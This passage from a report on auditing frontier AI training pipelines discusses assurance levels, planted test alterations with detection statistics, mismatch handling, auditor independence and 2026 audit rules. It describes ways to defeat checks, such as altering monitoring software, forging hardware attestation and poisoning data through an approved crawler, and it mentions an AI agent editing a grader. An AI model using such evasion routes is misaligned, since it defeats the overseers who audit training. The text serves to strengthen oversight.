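AAL-1 is the only level clearly feasible now. The forecast for AAL-2 depended on better ways to protect operators' secrets and on standard methods. In September 2026, Krywko reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit, so the condition about standard methods has probably not been met. The August investigation at OpenAI was closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2, because it lasted less than three weeks and relied on transcripts that the company supplied.

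File 577, the unlisted data file in the earlier example run, helps explain why only AAL-4 can deal with deliberate deception. Suppose management knows about the file and wants to hide it. At AAL-1, the head of training states that there were 576 files, and the auditor accepts this. At AAL-2, the auditor samples the training records, but management has kept the file out of them. At AAL-3, the auditor can watch the whole pipeline and would probably notice the file, unless management had also altered the monitoring software to ignore it. At each of these levels, the auditor's evidence depends on something management can control.

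An AAL-4 audit adds evidence from sources that have no common weak point, so management would have to defeat all of them at once. One team might examine the chips while another, chosen separately, examines the logs. A third group attacks the monitoring, and employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden computing.

Brundage and colleagues expect such an audit to rule out material deception, meaning deception large enough to change the conclusion. This is slightly too strong, since they also acknowledge that the audit could miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography. Their example of an AAL-4 conclusion relies partly on hardware attestation. An operator with physical access to today's chips can forge that attestation, which is one good reason to agree with them that AAL-4 is infeasible at present.

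### Which evidence belongs at which level

In Brundage and colleagues' framework, AAL-3 includes records that prove how a model was trained, and AAL-4 includes hardware attestation and tamper-evident logging across the whole infrastructure. The other entries below follow from the assumptions behind each level and the access required for each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Level where it first fits | Reason |
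|---|---|---|
| Operator statements | AAL-1 | The auditor accepts most of them. At higher levels they mainly suggest where to look |
| Black-box tests of the finished model | AAL-1 | They need only the ability to query the model |
| Signed manifests, approvals and samples of the log | AAL-2 | The auditor can compare them with real files, but cannot tell whether the operator left something out |
| White-box tests of the finished model | AAL-2 for some internal data, AAL-3 for full access | They need activations or weights |
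| Replay of randomly chosen stretches | AAL-3 | It needs checkpoints, training data and a full list of runs |
| Hardware attestation on the operator's own premises | AAL-3 | It can stop intruders and AI agents, but not an owner who tampers with the chips |
| Hardware attestation under independent guard, network taps, and a log of the whole infrastructure with outside witnesses | AAL-4 | Together they could expose an operator that controls its own staff and software |
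| A mathematical proof of the whole run | AAL-4 | It would withstand a dishonest operator, but nobody can yet produce one for a frontier model |

Strong evidence of one kind does not raise the level of the whole audit. An operator could start a log with outside witnesses this year, and a later audit would still be at AAL-1 if the auditor took management's word for which runs the log covered. The operator should start the log anyway, because auditors cannot recreate records that nobody made at the time.

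### Planting alterations to measure the checks

An operator may have hourly digest comparisons, daily replays and a team of AI reviewers without knowing how often they would catch a real alteration. The auditor can measure this by planting harmless alterations and counting how many the checks catch:

1. The auditor prepares a secret list of alterations and dates with one or two people at the operator who do not run the checks. It logs a commitment to the list before the test begins. The auditor then cannot drop the misses, and an insider cannot pass off a real alteration as part of the test.
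2. It plants the alterations without warning, mostly in a small parallel run that never feeds into a released model. In the live pipeline, it makes only changes that cannot affect training. For example, an extra blank line in a grader's code changes the file's digest but not the scores.
3. It counts an alteration as caught only if someone traces it to the right place within an agreed time, such as 48 hours. An alert that staff dismiss counts as a miss. Otherwise, the test would give full marks to alarms like the one that OpenAI's staff did not act on in June 2026.
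4. It removes every planted alteration, confirms from the digests that the pipeline is back in its approved state, and reveals the list.

The list might include an undeclared data file, a looser pass mark in a grader, a changed learning rate, a swapped checkpoint and an approval signed with a cancelled key.

Suppose the auditor plants 20 alterations and the operator's checks catch all 20. This does not show that the checks catch everything. If their true detection rate is d, the chance of catching all 20 is d^20. The auditor can look for the value of d that makes this chance 5%:

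d = 0.05^(1/20) = 0.861

If the checks' true detection rate were below about 86%, they would catch all 20 planted alterations less than one time in 20. The auditor can therefore report with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 86%. If the checks had caught 19 of the 20, this lower bound would fall to 78%. At the same confidence level, showing a detection rate of at least 95% takes 59 planted alterations with no misses, and showing at least 99% takes 299.

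The bound is also much weaker for any one kind of alteration. If the 20 alterations were four each of five kinds, the checks would have caught all four swapped checkpoints, and the lower bound for swapped checkpoints alone would be only 47%.

The auditor also needs to count false alarms, since a system that raises an alarm every day would catch every planted change. The auditor can choose 20 periods in which to plant nothing. If the checks raise no alarms in those periods, the false-alarm rate is probably below 14% per period.

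These figures apply only to alterations like the planted ones. The formula treats the 20 as a random sample of possible alterations, but a real attacker will not choose at random. An attacker who understands the checks will look for something they miss. Hourly digest comparisons might catch 20 of 20 edited files but would miss 250 poisoned web pages that arrived through the approved crawler. Khilar's backdoor test, described earlier, failed completely once the attacker had adapted to it.

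The alterations should also vary. Twenty small edits to the same grader are hardly better than one, because a rule that catches the first will probably catch the rest. The auditor could ask outside specialists to design half of the alterations, show them how the checks work and pay them for each alteration that goes undetected. It should publish the results for each kind of alteration separately. The operator would learn more from a low score on the specialists' alterations than from another perfect score on the easy ones.

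### When a record does not match

In a long run, some digests and replays will fail to match even if nobody has tampered with anything. The operator will usually prefer to call this a hardware fault, and the auditor may be under pressure to agree. They should therefore settle the procedure before the audit starts:

1. The auditor gets copies of the files, the logs and the identity of the machine before anyone repairs or restarts it.
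2. Both sides repeat the comparison on other machines.
3. They look for an explanation that someone recorded before the mismatch came to light, such as a logged crash. An explanation written afterwards is an operator statement, so it needs support from something else, such as a chip that fails a test in front of the auditor.
4. The auditor classifies the mismatch as a fault, an accidental change, a deliberate change or unexplained. If nobody finds the cause within an agreed time, such as 14 days, it stays unexplained in the report.

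The form of the damage often helps distinguish a fault from tampering. A bad disk or chip tends to produce random errors, such as a file that no longer opens or a number that is wildly wrong. It is very unlikely to change a pass mark from 0.9 to 0.6 and leave the program working. Faults also tend to recur on particular machines, while tampering is more likely to be linked to a particular account, file or handover between teams. However, a careful attacker could imitate a fault, for example by damaging a checkpoint so that the run restarts from a poisoned one. These signs can help auditors decide where to look first, but they cannot establish the cause on their own.

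A high number of faults can also trigger a wider investigation. If the two sides expect about 20 cases of silent data corruption in a run, and the cases occur independently, the chance of 30 or more is about 2%. A limit of 30 would therefore be reasonable.

A count is no help with a single swapped checkpoint, so some mismatches should go to the board's independent committee on the same day:

- an unapproved change to a grader, the monitoring, the software that writes the log or the list of approvers
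- a log that no longer agrees with a root the witnesses signed
- a record that the operator committed to and now cannot produce
- any sign that someone deleted or repaired evidence before the auditor copied it

The auditor should report these directly to the committee, since the managers who run the pipeline may be responsible. The affected model should not move to wider use or release until the committee has the auditor's findings.

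### Who the auditor answers to, and for how long

Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, that people wait before moving between auditors and AI companies, and that firms keep auditing separate from consulting. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly warns that readers should question a firm's verdict on controls it helped design.

Keeping auditors financially independent is harder in such a small industry. According to Brundage and colleagues, rules elsewhere typically treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Six companies have signed the White House accord described below. A specialist firm that audited only those six, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each, so every client would exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher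 limit, or that firms could take on other kinds of work.

Philanthropy and payments from AI companies currently fund most outside assessments. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors have a reason to please them, even when the fee does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by insurers, by a fund that a regulator manages, or through a levy on the industry. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they misjudge a risk, but they mainly care about losses they have agreed to cover, which might not include the harm from a backdoor that serves a foreign state. Brundage and colleagues do not choose a funding method because there is little evidence about which works best. At AAL-3, however, they would require the money to come from someone other than the operator.

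Friendship, like money, can influence an auditor. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Chiodo told Krywko that people who have a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays find it difficult to criticise their new friends. Short visits reduce this risk but leave too little time to understand the pipeline. Rotating the evaluators every few months and having a second team repeat part of the work might be a reasonable compromise.

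A conclusion about a finished run can remain valid for years because the run's records no longer change. New facts could still overturn it, for example if the operator discovers that someone stole a signing key during the run, or if researchers find a flaw in the chips whose reports the auditor accepted. A conclusion about a pipeline still in use goes out of date much faster because the pipeline keeps changing.

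Brundage and colleagues propose that every certificate state the conditions it depends on and become invalid automatically when one of them no longer holds. For a pipeline, the conditions would include the versions of the graders, the checks and the software that writes the log. The auditor would review matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, do further reviews after events such as a release or an incident, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily.

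### A conclusion that claims no more than the evidence shows

An auditor could word its conclusion like this:

> We audited the training run that produced Model A (digest 7c1e…) between 1 March and 30 June 2026, at moderate assurance (AAL-2). We assumed that the operator was not trying to deceive us. After the operator had committed to its records of all 100,000 updates, we chose 300 at random and replayed them. If at least 1% of the updates had departed from the approved data, code or settings by enough for a replay to show it, we had about a 95% chance of replaying one of them. Two replays did not match the records. We traced one mismatch to a faulty chip and could not explain the other. We also planted 20 harmless alterations, and the operator's checks caught all 20. We are 95% confident that these checks catch at least 86% of alterations like those listed in the annex. We do not know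 how well they would work against someone who had studied them. Apart from the unexplained mismatch, we found no sign of an unapproved alteration. We did not look for poisoned material in the approved data, and we relied on the operator's statement that no unlogged run contributed to the model. We have no opinion on whether the model is safe. Our conclusions apply only to the model with the digest above, and we will withdraw them if we learn that any of the signing keys were stolen.

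A press office could easily shorten this to "independent auditors found no tampering". Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company publishes a summary, the auditor should confirm that it is fair. An auditor should refuse to confirm the shortened version because it omits the unexplained mismatch and the assumption of honesty.

### What the White House accord and state laws require

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's current term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page accord calls for internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

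The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the promises remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

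Little of this concerns training integrity. As Mascellino describes them, the controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Such controls would cover an AI agent that broke into the training cluster to edit a grader, but might not cover an employee who made the same edit. Neither the accord's four layers nor the December commitments mention manifests, approvals or records of the data.

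Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, requires an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start on January 1, 2028, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

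FMG's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* explains that these audits test whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Their value therefore depends on what the developer has written there. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists topics for the framework that include catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models, but not training integrity. Cybersecurity might cover part of it, particularly since Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the act as modelled in significant part on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. If the act follows SB 53's rule on protecting unreleased weights, an auditor may look at swapped or edited checkpoints, but will probably examine datasets, settings and graders only if the developer has made promises about them.

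Two other states are mainly deciding who may act as an auditor. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California's SB 813 sets up working groups on standards for auditing organisations, and that AB 1405 creates a register and bars unregistered firms from auditing AI. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license auditors. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on some of these, so it is not a neutral source on their importance.

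Audit firms that comment on these rules have a more direct interest. Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI assurance, as the article discloses. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, 2026) advises boards on more active oversight. Duggan is a partner at EY, an accounting and consulting firm that also sells assurance services. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who also work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research. All of them could gain from greater demand for audits, so readers should be cautious about their estimates of how much auditing the industry needs.

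Desai's main criticism does not depend on that interest. The accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Until someone sets those rules, each company and its auditor will settle most of these questions in their contract. The six signatories could still include training integrity in those contracts and give auditors access to the logs, the right to choose samples and permission to plant alterations.
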